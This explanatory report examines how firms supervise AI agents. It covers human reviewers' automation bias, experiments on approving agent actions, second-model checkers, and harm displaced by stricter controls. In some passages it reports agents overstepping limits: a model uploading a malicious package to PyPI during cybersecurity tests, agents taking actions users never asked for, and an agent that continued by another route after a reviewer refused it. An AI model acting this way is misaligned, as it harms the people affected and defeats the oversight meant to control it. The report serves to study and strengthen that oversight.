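An answer that was right earlier in a conversation can be wrong when repeated later. Tang and colleagues describe a customer who asked a financial platform's agent how to reset her identity verification. The agent found the correct procedure, which made resets unavailable in restricted jurisdictions. When she asked again several messages later, the agent gave essentially the same answer, but it should have reconsidered how to handle her request. Tang and colleagues built a system to catch such failures, and it gave the expected result in all 616 test cases. They wrote the cases themselves, however, and treat the result as proof that the software follows its specification, not that it makes agents safer.

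An agent can also stop too often. Suppose 10 of 500 conversations a day fall outside the agent's domain. If it flags 90% of those and 5% of the others, staff receive about 34 conversations, only nine of which needed their attention. The tests therefore need ordinary requests, like the harmless alerts in the bank's profile, as well as strange ones.

The agent's own judgment isn't a sufficient safeguard. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of more serious incidents from its cybersecurity tests, which found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. An agent may therefore explain away evidence of a boundary because it is trying to finish the task. The law firm could use a second model to look for requests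 for advice, and have its software reply that a lawyer will answer.

### Why firms understate the risk

A lower-risk label usually means fewer tests, fewer reviews and an earlier launch, and companies can choose a lenient label whether supervision follows the sector or the action. A law firm can call its intake agent "customer support". A bank can classify a wire transfer that a person sends with one click as a draft, which counts as fully reversible, even though the transfer can't be reversed after the click.

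Because Hsu and colleagues treat a claim without evidence as unprofiled, the bank would have to show what happens after the click and how carefully people review the drafts. It also helps if someone other than the team that wants to launch the agent chooses the label. Using several kinds of limit makes a false label less useful, since an intake agent the firm calls "customer support" would still need approval to send an engagement letter.

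### How far the views can be combined

Software can recognise the type of action, so a firm can start by giving each type a default control and then adjust it to the sector's rules. Those rules often tighten the control, as when a lawyer must approve a message that a shop's agent could send alone. They can also loosen it, as with the bank's provisional credit, so a firm can't apply the strictest rule every time.

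A few limits should apply in every sector and to every action. An agent shouldn't evade a restriction, resist a person who tries to stop it, or give itself new permissions. This list has to be short because many rules that seem universal don't suit every job. A ban on submitting forms to outside websites would have prevented the false police tip, but it would make an agent that books deliveries useless.

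Mixed cases still need experts from each sector involved. A payments engineer can decide when the bank's software should block a transfer, but only a lawyer can decide whether "two years" was information or advice. A firm could avoid some of these disputes by splitting a mixed agent into several narrower ones, but it would then also have to test the handovers between them.

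## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

The sample profiles for the law firm and the bank place their agents at tier T2, where a person approves every material action. This protects clients and customers only if the person notices when a proposal is wrong. Many firms depend on such reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. In two recent experiments, people who had to approve each action missed about 40% of the actions they should have stopped in one and about 86% in the other. Reviewers tend to do better when the task belongs to their own job.

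### Why attention fades

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an essay mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But even a motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. The person also gets out of practice, yet has to take over in the hardest cases.

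If a bank analyst reviews 100 agent-written summaries a day and 98 are right, approving them without reading rarely has a bad result, so experience doesn't teach the analyst to slow down. A long queue adds pressure to approve quickly. As the agent improves, errors become rarer and the analyst gets less practice at spotting them.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence that contradicts it. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Mosier and colleagues named the bias and distinguished two kinds of error that result from it. An analyst who misses a suspicious deposit because the agent didn't flag it makes an *omission error*. An analyst who rightly doubts an account but closes the alert because the agent recommends closing it makes a *commission error*.

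The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI favorably. An approval screen that accepts a proposal with one click but requires a written reason for a rejection also makes rejecting more work than accepting.

Some reviewers never see the information they need to judge an agent's action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Similarly, a bank clerk might be asked to approve "update payment record" without seeing the old and new account numbers.

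### Experiments on approving an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a programming agent's commands in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

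The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic used the result to promote an automated check, so careful users may do better than 13.6%. Fatigue is a likely reason for the decline during sessions, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

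| How people gave permission | Requests they saw | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model passed eight actions and asked about the rest | 10 | 54% |
| Set rules in advance for four kinds of action | 11 on average | 40% |

The people who set rules did worst because they mostly chose "ask me" and then approved the agent's requests. Some of them joined after random assignment had ended, so that comparison is a little less reliable.

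People considered what they were approving. Among those who reviewed every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling. They seem to have judged actions by whether they looked helpful or harmful, not by whether anyone had requested them. That is a weak defence against an agent that exceeds its instructions, because it often does so to be helpful. Participants in all three groups felt in control.

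Even reviewers who actively check an agent's work can miss its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected its output, but missed hidden defects because they never made the one check that would have exposed them. They were about equally confident on every task, though their success varied widely.

### Reviewers in banking, law and customer service

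Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a loan or a job and chose one applicant from each pair. Some worked alone, while others had advice from one of two AI systems. The "generic" system used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, while the "fair" system ignored gender and nationality.

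The professionals followed the generic system as often as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people could still override it to suit their own preferences.

Inattention doesn't explain this result. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, so they had a reason to follow a system that predicted performance. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. A bank that expects its reviewers to correct discrimination has to tell them so, and it must not penalise them for business lost as a result.

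The evidence from law comes mostly from students. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study in which about 100 law students finished by using AI to revise a memo. Weaker drafts often improved, but stronger ones sometimes got worse, so a lawyer who accepts an agent's changes too readily can spoil good work. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had encountered an invented citation reported checking more often.

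In customer service, a person may have to take over a conversation as well as judge it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 experiment with 647 workers at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Randomly chosen workers supervised an agent that handled simple chats, and monitoring software alerted them to problems. The table compares these chats with similar ones that a person handled from the start.

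| Who stepped in | Chats | Customer rating (out of 5) | Customers who returned with the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, after software detected a request the agent couldn't handle | 4,879 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker, after software detected frustration | 954 | 0.93 lower | 6 percentage points more |
| Worker, before any alert | 1,362 | 0.52 lower | 3 points fewer, though possibly by chance |
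| Nobody | 3,874 | 0.86 lower | No clear change |

Workers rescued chats with technical failures, which they usually joined early. Alerts about customer frustration tended to come late in the chat, and workers then wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. The matching can't fully rule out that angry customers are harder to satisfy whoever helps them. Still, a shop would do well to hand over a conversation at the first failed attempt instead of waiting for the customer to get angry.

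### When review helps

Experts doing their own kind of work are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Three other studies of this kind did find the bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker. Many of the remaining studies paid online workers to make unfamiliar judgments, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

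*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a similar difference between cadets at the US Military Academy and the general public. The cadets wrongly switched to an AI's answer in 3.9% of cases, and the public in 9.0%. Training may explain this, but cadets differ from the public in other ways.

Medical staff also chose well among AI-written replies to patients. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in 1,570 drafts. The 132 drafts that staff used averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 for the discarded ones. Staff routinely rejected drafts, discarding most of them. But a few subtle omissions, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used.

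A human and an AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a unit that makes different tests comparable. But in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. The same researchers' 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found differences of 0.64 and 0.23, respectively.

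In most firms, a second opinion could therefore make the work worse. Humans and AI working together did better when they handled different parts of the task, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the division of work may not be the cause. In a law firm, for example, software could check quotations against their sources while a lawyer judges the argument.

### What approval logs reveal

A firm can learn something about its reviewers from records it already keeps. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to run a command or take another action, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work. Plans are easier to judge than single commands and come up less often.

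Careful reviewers could still approve 97% of an agent's commands, because most commands are harmless. To judge the reviewers, the firm has to compare their approval rate with how often the agent is wrong. If an audit finds that 5% of an agent's proposals are wrong, but reviewers reject or correct only 1%, they are catching at most a fifth of the errors.

Hsu and colleagues suggest several measures from the log, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds measures of the queue.

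| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approval | Staff approve two-page letters within five seconds | A letter may stay open while the reviewer does something else |
| Edit rate | No changes in 500 drafts | Reviewers may correct only the style |
| Rejection rate | Far fewer rejections than known errors | Reviewers may fix errors instead of rejecting the proposal, or reject correct ones |
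| Approvals per hour and age of the queue | Approvals speed up as the queue grows | Easy cases may have arrived together |

Reviewers can reject few outputs and still review them thoroughly. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), a study of people working with agents, users discarded 1% of 627 main outputs but had 56.5% substantially revised.

If reviewers can't keep up with the queue, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers.

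### Testing reviewers with inserted errors

The most direct way to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes is to put wrong proposals into their queue and count how many they stop. For example, a bank whose clerks review corrections to failed payments can take an old correction, change one digit of the account number and add it to the queue. If a clerk approves it, software intercepts it before any money moves, and the bank records a miss. The bank must test the interception first, because if it failed, the payment would go out with the wrong account number.

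Suppose the clerks catch 42 of 60 inserted errors, or 70%. With so few errors, luck could have affected the result. A standard way to calculate the range of plausible catch rates is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.70), n is the number of inserted errors (60), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 57% to 80%. If the clerks see 200 real errors a year and catch them at the same rate, they will miss about 60, though it could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 85. A cautious bank would use 57% when it sets its approval thresholds. The bank would need more than 300 inserted errors to narrow the interval to about five points either side.

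The average can also hide a weakness in catching one kind of error. Perhaps 30 of the errors were wrong amounts, of which the clerks caught 29, and 30 were wrong account numbers, of which they caught 13. These clerks need a screen that compares the account number with the one on the previous payment, rather than more reminders to pay attention.

Planting errors to test reviewers may make them unusually alert. If a clerk normally sees 100 proposals a day with two real errors, planting three more a day would complete a 60-error test in 20 working days but more than double the number of errors the clerk sees. Planting one a day would disturb the work less but take about three months. Some extra alertness is welcome, though, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends planting faults regularly to keep reviewers in practice.

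### Why reflexive approval changes the tier

Hsu and colleagues move an agent from T2 to T3 when staff approve its actions without reading them. If the clerks approve each correction within two seconds, the agent is in effect deciding alone, and a person intervenes only when something prompts them to, as with a T3 agent.

The bank's T2 claim is then false. The bank can either restore real review or test the agent as a T3 system, including whether the agent asks for help at the right moments and whether staff respond well. An agent built for T2 may have no triggers for asking for help, because its designers expected a person to check everything, so it could be less safe than an agent designed for T3 from the start.

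Hsu and colleagues don't say how low a catch rate must be before approval counts as reflexive. A bank should set a limit before it sees the results, for example that the whole confidence interval for the catch rate must lie above 50%. Under that limit, the agent would stay at T2 if reviewers caught 42 of 60 errors. If they caught 35, the interval would be about 46% to 70%, so the agent would move to T3.

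### Unrealistic errors and punished staff

Errors inserted to test reviewers may not resemble real ones. Changing a digit is easy, while writing a summary that leaves out one important fact takes more work, and the omission is probably harder to catch. If most of the inserted errors are the easy kind, the test would overstate the catch rate. A firm can base inserted errors on past mistakes, but only on those someone has found. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests also having people re-examine past cases without time pressure, then comparing their conclusions with what reviewers caught at normal speed.

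Each case the bank inserts also needs a clear right answer. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. If experts disagree about an inserted case, a reviewer's "miss" may be a reasonable decision.

Staff may fear that the bank will use the test against them. A clerk who could lose a bonus for one miss has a reason to reject anything doubtful, which would improve the score but delay correct payments. The bank can tell staff that it runs such tests, report results by team, and count wrongly rejected payments as well as misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and ensuring that overriding the system doesn't harm the careers of reviewers judged on speed.

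### Reviewers without power

A firm can blame a reviewer for an error that the reviewer had no real chance to stop. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Green, who compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers. Green concluded that people generally couldn't do what the policies required.

An agent may also carry on after a reviewer refuses its request. A programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the programmer couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends tracing a rejected action through the system to see whether the rejection blocks every path, and checking that a modified action needs new approval. The paper's own approval queue failed this kind of audit.

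Human sign-off may still serve a purpose when reviewers rarely intervene, because someone has to be accountable. But it is fair to hold reviewers accountable only if they have the time, information and authority to reject the agent's work. If a bank gives a clerk 20 seconds for a check that takes two minutes, the manager who set the pace should be accountable for the mistakes the clerk misses.

### Fewer reviews and better information

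Asking reviewers less often should help, because the testers' performance fell in long sessions, but it isn't enough by itself. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 requests were no more careful than those who saw 18, although the task took only about two minutes, which was probably too short to tire anyone.

Choosing the right cases to review may matter more than the agent's average accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's.

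Reviewers also need to know where to look. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a lawyer who has no evidence of where a tool tends to fail must either verify everything or accept a serious risk. The clerks' 43% catch rate on account numbers in the bank's test would be that kind of evidence. For commands and payments, the request should also show whether the action is reversible.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. This should reduce commission errors, because the reviewer has to notice any disagreement. It takes longer, so it suits a loan refusal better than a $20 refund.

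### A second model as reviewer

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check by a second model, which isn't subject to fatigue, blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. Using both would have raised the catch rate to just 89.6%.

A model may also resist pressure better than a person. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), human advisers often left out warnings about high-risk investments when investors pressed them, while AI models almost never did.

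Such checkers also miss mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded what the user had authorised. It missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic doesn't consider the check a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes work.

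A stricter automated checker can also overwhelm human reviewers with false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had models check another system's answers using a detailed record of how it had reached them. For 1,000 answers, half of them wrong, a checker with the record would catch seven more errors but wrongly flag 105 more correct answers. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it concerned reduced the false alarms.

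Adding more checkers helps little if they tend to miss the same errors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) makes this argument about checkers built on the same model. Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors. If their misses were independent, two together would miss 1%. But if half of each checker's misses come from a weakness they all share, at least 5% of errors will get through however many checkers the bank adds. A checker built on a different model should share fewer weaknesses, but will probably still share some. The bank can test any checker with the errors it inserts for its clerks, and give the clerks a random sample of what the checker approved to review.

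## Does a profile reduce harm or move it elsewhere?

A profile covers one deployment, so its evidence is about what that agent does. It doesn't include what happens after the agent turns a customer away and she calls a phone line instead. When a firm tightens an agent's limits, the agent may make fewer mistakes while people elsewhere make more. *Harm displacement* is a fall in harm in one place that causes a rise in another. To detect it, a firm has to count losses everywhere the harm could move and estimate what they would have been without the profile.

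### A monthly harm account

At a hypothetical bank, an agent and phone staff both decide claims from customers who dispute a card payment. The bank introduces a stricter profile that requires the agent to demand more evidence before it pays a claim. The losses below are invented.

| Monthly loss | Before | After | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments by the agent | $20,000 | $6,000 | The bank |
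| Wrongful refusals | $3,000 | $12,000 | Customers |
| Wrong payments by phone staff | $4,000 | $9,000 | The bank |
| Total | $27,000 | $27,000 | |

The agent's wrong payments fall by 70%, but total harm stays the same, which a manager who looked only at the agent would miss. The agent now refuses honest customers who can't find a receipt. Some of the people it refuses, including fraudsters, ring the phone line, where hurried staff pay too many of them.

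The total also doesn't show that losses shift from the bank to its customers. The bank's losses fall by $9,000, from $24,000 to $15,000, while customers' losses rise by the same amount, from $3,000 to $12,000.

Adding the lines together assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone. A bank won't notice $200, but a customer may need it for food. If the bank counted each dollar a customer loses as two, the total would rise from $30,000 to $39,000. There is no agreed figure for that weight, so the bank should report each group's losses as well as the total. Rare disasters also need a separate line. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time can still have a good average, even if it causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

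The account still leaves out the cost of supervision. If the profile adds 2,000 reviews a month at $3 each, the extra $6,000 a month makes things worse overall. The bank should also compare equal numbers of claims and count each loss only once. If phone staff later pay a claim that the agent wrongly refused, the customer has lost only the time she spent waiting and calling.

### Customers who are refused or kept waiting

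Banks' controls on financial crime show how a safeguard can harm the people it turns away. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) found that inactivity and concerns about financial crime were by far the most common reasons British firms refuse or close accounts. Some of those concerns had little to do with the individual customer. Firms often turned away people from certain groups because they considered the whole group risky or didn't want to pay for extra checks. Other people had trouble because they had no utility bill, or because staff assumed that someone with a learning disability couldn't manage an account.

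About 1.1 million British adults had no payment account in May 2022. Some of them didn't want one, and the FCA doesn't estimate how many had no account because of crime controls. It couldn't measure the harm precisely, partly because firms kept poor records. Many firms couldn't say how many customers from a particular business sector they had refused, and staff often recorded the reason as "other".

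Even the refusal rates for basic accounts were misleading, because much of the wide variation between banks came from how they kept records. Some banks checked for financial crime before the customer could begin an application, so they recorded very few refusals. An agent could likewise keep its recorded refusals low by telling a customer that she doesn't qualify before it opens a claim. The harm account therefore has to include everyone who asks for help, not just those who make a formal claim.

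Complaints about closed bank accounts are weak evidence of why the accounts were closed. American Banker's *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* reports that American consumers increasingly describe closures with little or no explanation. It is still unclear whether fraud software, more cautious banks or pressure from regulators explains the complaints.

Delay can do harm even if the customer eventually gets the right answer. In the Taobao trial by Wang and colleagues, when workers took over a chat only after software detected frustration, the chat lasted at least 40% longer than similar chats without an AI agent. In a law firm, a two-day wait for a lawyer's approval could make a correct document miss the court's deadline.

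### Channels with weaker controls

Customers who lose one service may turn to a riskier one. Regulators call it *de-risking* when banks drop whole groups of customers instead of managing the risk of each. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2023) warned that this drives financial activity out of the regulated system. The Norwegian Refugee Council reports that de-risking pushes aid organisations towards less regulated money-transfer services and towards carrying large amounts of cash across borders. A bank that drops an aid organisation lowers its own risk but makes the organisation's money harder to trace.

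Employees may get around a strict profile in a similar way. If a law firm's agent can't open a file until a partner approves, an associate in a hurry might paste the file into a personal chatbot account. The agent would have no violations on record, but the client's confidential information would be on a system the firm doesn't control. The agent's logs can't show what staff do with other tools, so the firm would have to ask them what they use or check its network traffic.

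Fraudsters look for weaker channels. Chip cards are hard to counterfeit, and many countries saw more fraud in remote payments, such as online purchases, soon after introducing them. But Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found no such surge in the United States. On debit card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, remote fraud rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 of payments in the two years before the main switch to chips in 2015, and by less than 2 cents in the two years after. Anyone who compared only 2015 with 2017 might have blamed chips for a rise that had already begun.

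Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to move, because they could still commit fraud in shops, and that companies already had fairly good defences against remote fraud. Displacement therefore depends on how attractive the alternatives are. The bank in the harm account might prevent some displacement by having its phone staff follow the same evidence rules as the agent.

Criminals can also keep the same channel and change their method. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) found that stronger identity checks still work against the fraud they were designed to stop, but criminals increasingly trick customers into approving payments themselves. An agent that checks only whether a request comes from the real customer would let such a payment through.

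### Losses that another firm or customer pays

Chip cards also moved losses between companies. From October 2015, a shop without a chip terminal generally had to pay for in-person fraud that the card's issuer would previously have covered. In another briefing for the Kansas City Fed, Hayashi calculated who bore the losses on the same kind of debit network. Total in-person fraud rose from 10.1 cents per $100 in 2017 to 14.9 cents in 2021, but issuers' losses fell between 2019 and 2021. In 2021, merchants lost 7.9 cents per $100, issuers 4.3 and cardholders 2.5. An issuer that looked only at its own losses would have thought the fraud problem was improving when it was getting worse.

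The cardholders lost more even though the law and the networks' rules protecting them had not changed. Banks may have made refunds harder to get, or customers may have reported fraud more slowly, but Hayashi's data can't show which. In Europe, customers bore about 85% of losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, mainly because scammers had persuaded them to send the money. A bank that counted only the money it refunded would miss most of that harm.

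An agent's profile could shift losses in the same way. If one bank's agent starts rejecting a type of forged invoice, the forger may send it to another bank. The first bank can't see what the forger does next, so it can't tell whether it stopped the fraud or moved it elsewhere.

### Overloaded reviewers and postponed losses

A profile that escalates more cases can overload reviewers, who may then miss errors even in their existing work. Reviewing can also harm the staff who do it. Wang and colleagues warn that staff who only supervise agents would constantly deal with customers the agent had already frustrated, and could become exhausted or lose skills they no longer practise.

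Restricting an agent can postpone harm by creating a backlog. Suppose a bank stops its agent from closing alerts about possible money laundering. Wrong closures fall immediately, but if 10,000 alerts arrive each month and analysts can close only 9,000, then 6,000 are waiting after six months. Some of them may concern crimes that the bank should already have reported. A harm account for the first month would show the drop in wrong closures but almost none of the harm from the delay.

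### How much harm usually moves

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, because extra police on one street may send offenders to the next. They also look for the opposite effect, *diffusion of benefits*, in which crime falls in places the measure didn't target.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. They found that displacement, where crime moves elsewhere, was the exception and was usually smaller than the gain when it did occur. The evaluations contained 574 observations, according to the abstract of a 2017 reprint. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion, where the benefits spread beyond the measure's target, in 27%.

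Displacement looks more common in *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review by the security research centre CREST. Of the 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 (55%) found some sign of it. Part of the gap probably arises because CREST counts a study if any of its observations shows displacement, and one study may contain many observations. CREST also found diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that measured it, but researchers may have measured it mainly where they expected to find it. None of these percentages is the share of harm that moved.

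A firm can measure displacement by dividing the rise in harm elsewhere by the fall in harm where it targeted the profile. In the bank's account, the rises of $9,000 and $5,000 add up to the $14,000 fall in harm from the agent, so displacement is 100%. If harm from refusals and phone errors had risen by only $4,000 in total, displacement would have been about 29% and the profile would have prevented $10,000 of harm. CREST likewise recommends comparing the harm displaced with the harm prevented, and doesn't treat every sign of displacement as a failure.

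Two large experiments in Colombia show how much the result can vary. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) found that more policing and city services on chosen streets in Bogotá mostly moved crime, especially property crime, to neighbouring streets. The working paper version rules out a fall in total crime of more than 2–3%, but contains weaker evidence that murders and rapes fell by 5% across the city. That fall may have been the main benefit, and a simple count of crimes would have missed it.

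In Medellín, researchers randomly chose 384 of 967 high-crime street segments for six months of extra patrols. *Hot spots policing in a high-crime environment* reports fewer car thefts, no sign of displacement, and fewer thefts in nearby hot spots as well.

Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a lasting motive, such as theft for money, are more likely to move than crimes of passion. Payment fraud has such a motive, so a bank should expect more of it to move than the averages imply. The crime studies are a poor guide to wrongful refusals, because a refused customer isn't an offender looking for another target and the number of wrongful refusals depends mostly on the bank's rule.

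Safety measures can also fail because people feel protected and take more risks, known as *risk compensation*. Staff might give an agent harder cases once it has a profile, or read its drafts less carefully. In studies from other fields, such reactions usually cancel only part of the benefit. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving after car safety rules, but the safety devices had a much larger effect. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reached a similar conclusion about masks. A bank can check for this by recording whether its staff give the agent different work after the profile starts.

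### Study designs that can detect displacement

The easiest test is a trial run that doesn't affect customers. The bank applies the new profile to live claims and records what the agent would have paid, refused or escalated, while the old rules still decide each claim. If the bank knows which claims were valid, it can estimate the change in wrong payments and wrongful refusals. It can't learn how people will react, because the agent hasn't refused anyone under the new profile and no reviewer's queue has grown. The bank could therefore have used a trial run to predict the first two lines of the harm account, but not the rise in the phone staff's errors.

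To measure reactions, the bank has to use the new profile on some real claims and the old one on others. It is better to assign the profiles at random to whole teams, each with its own reviewers and queue, than to individual claims. If individual claims were randomized, the same reviewers would handle both groups. If the new profile sent them 300 extra cases a day, they would rush the old profile's cases too. Both groups would get worse, so comparing them would not reveal the damage.

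The cost is that cases within a team resemble one another, so each adds less information. With m cases per team, the required sample grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ measures how alike the cases in a team are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.01 and each team handles 500 cases, the factor is about 6, so those 500 cases are worth only 83 independent ones. Even with unlimited cases, a team would never be worth more than 100. Beyond a certain point, the bank needs more teams instead of more cases.

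Separate teams don't solve the problem if all customers share one phone line. The bank can record which team first received each claim and follow that customer for, say, 90 days. If phone staff then wrongly pay someone a new-profile team refused, the bank counts the payment against the new profile. Fraudsters may return under other names, so it would be safer to assign profiles to whole regions, each with its own phone line.

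If the bank wants every team to have the profile eventually, it can introduce it in stages. Four teams might start in January, four in February and four in March, in random order. The teams still waiting show what would have happened without the profile, for example if fraud rises everywhere in February. But if fraudsters move from covered teams to waiting ones, the profile will look better than it is, and some of the benefit will disappear once every team has it.

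The same problem affects comparisons with a channel that never gets the profile. In the harm account, the agent's wrong payments fall by $14,000 while the phone staff's rise by $5,000, a net fall of $9,000. An analyst who treated the phone line as unaffected would add the displaced $5,000 to the benefit instead of subtracting it, and conclude that the profile had cut wrong payments by $19,000. A channel is useful for comparison only if customers and fraudsters can't easily switch to it. In Medellín, the researchers also watched streets outside the experiment to test whether crime had moved there.

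A study also has to last long enough. CREST found that offenders tended to change the timing of their crimes when they thought extra patrols were temporary. Reviewers might likewise be careful during a four-week trial and relax afterwards. In the Taobao experiment, every worker got the agent the day after the 17-day trial ended, so later results had no comparison group.

### Why closer watching finds more errors

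A new profile usually brings better logs and more audits, so a firm may record more incidents even if the agent makes fewer errors. Suppose an agent makes 200 errors a month and the firm notices 10% of them, or 20. If the profile cuts errors to 100 but the firm now notices 50% of them, recorded incidents rise by 150%, to 50.

*Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2023) calls this *surveillance bias*, a difference in recorded frequency caused by how people look for something rather than by the actual risk. It has misled efforts to rank hospitals. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) found that American hospitals with higher quality scores took more precautions against blood clots but had worse clot rates. Hospitals that scanned more found more clots. According to MDedge, the quarter of hospitals that scanned least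 found 5.0 clots per 1,000 discharged patients, and the quarter that scanned most found 13.5.

Relying on staff to report errors is no better. California Healthline's *Hospital Errors 10 Times Higher Than Previously Estimated, Study Finds* describes a study in which Classen and colleagues compared three ways of finding harm to hospital patients. Together the methods found 393 harmful events. Systematic chart review by hospital employees found 354, automated indicators found 35, and voluntary reports found four. A firm that judges its agent by complaints and self-reports could miss nearly all the harm it causes.

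*Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, explains that monitoring may lower the true infection rate because staff get feedback or know that someone is checking. But better records and follow-up after discharge can raise the recorded rate. A firm that cancelled a profile because recorded incidents rose in the first quarter might be reacting only to better record-keeping.

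A *blind audit* of a random sample avoids much of this bias. The bank draws the same number of cases from before and after the change, including refusals, abandoned chats and phone calls. It removes the dates and any sign of which profile applied, mixes the cases and has the same auditors judge them all. Because the auditors look equally hard at every case, a difference between the periods is more likely to be real. The auditors may still recognise the new profile from the style of a letter, and the audit misses customers who gave up before the bank opened a record.

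The audit should also report how many cases it checked and found correct. *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery* makes this point about surgical complications, because the lack of a report doesn't prove that nothing went wrong. Readers can't work out an error rate from a log of ten errors unless they also know how many claims were audited, for example 500.

### Why rare harms need enormous samples

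A clean record proves little about rare errors, as with the test runs for a profile's floors. If an agent handles 3,000 cases without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be 1 in 1,000, because an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of making none in 3,000 cases.

Showing that a profile has lowered a rare error rate is much harder. The approximate number of cases needed in each group is

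n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates without and with the profile. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

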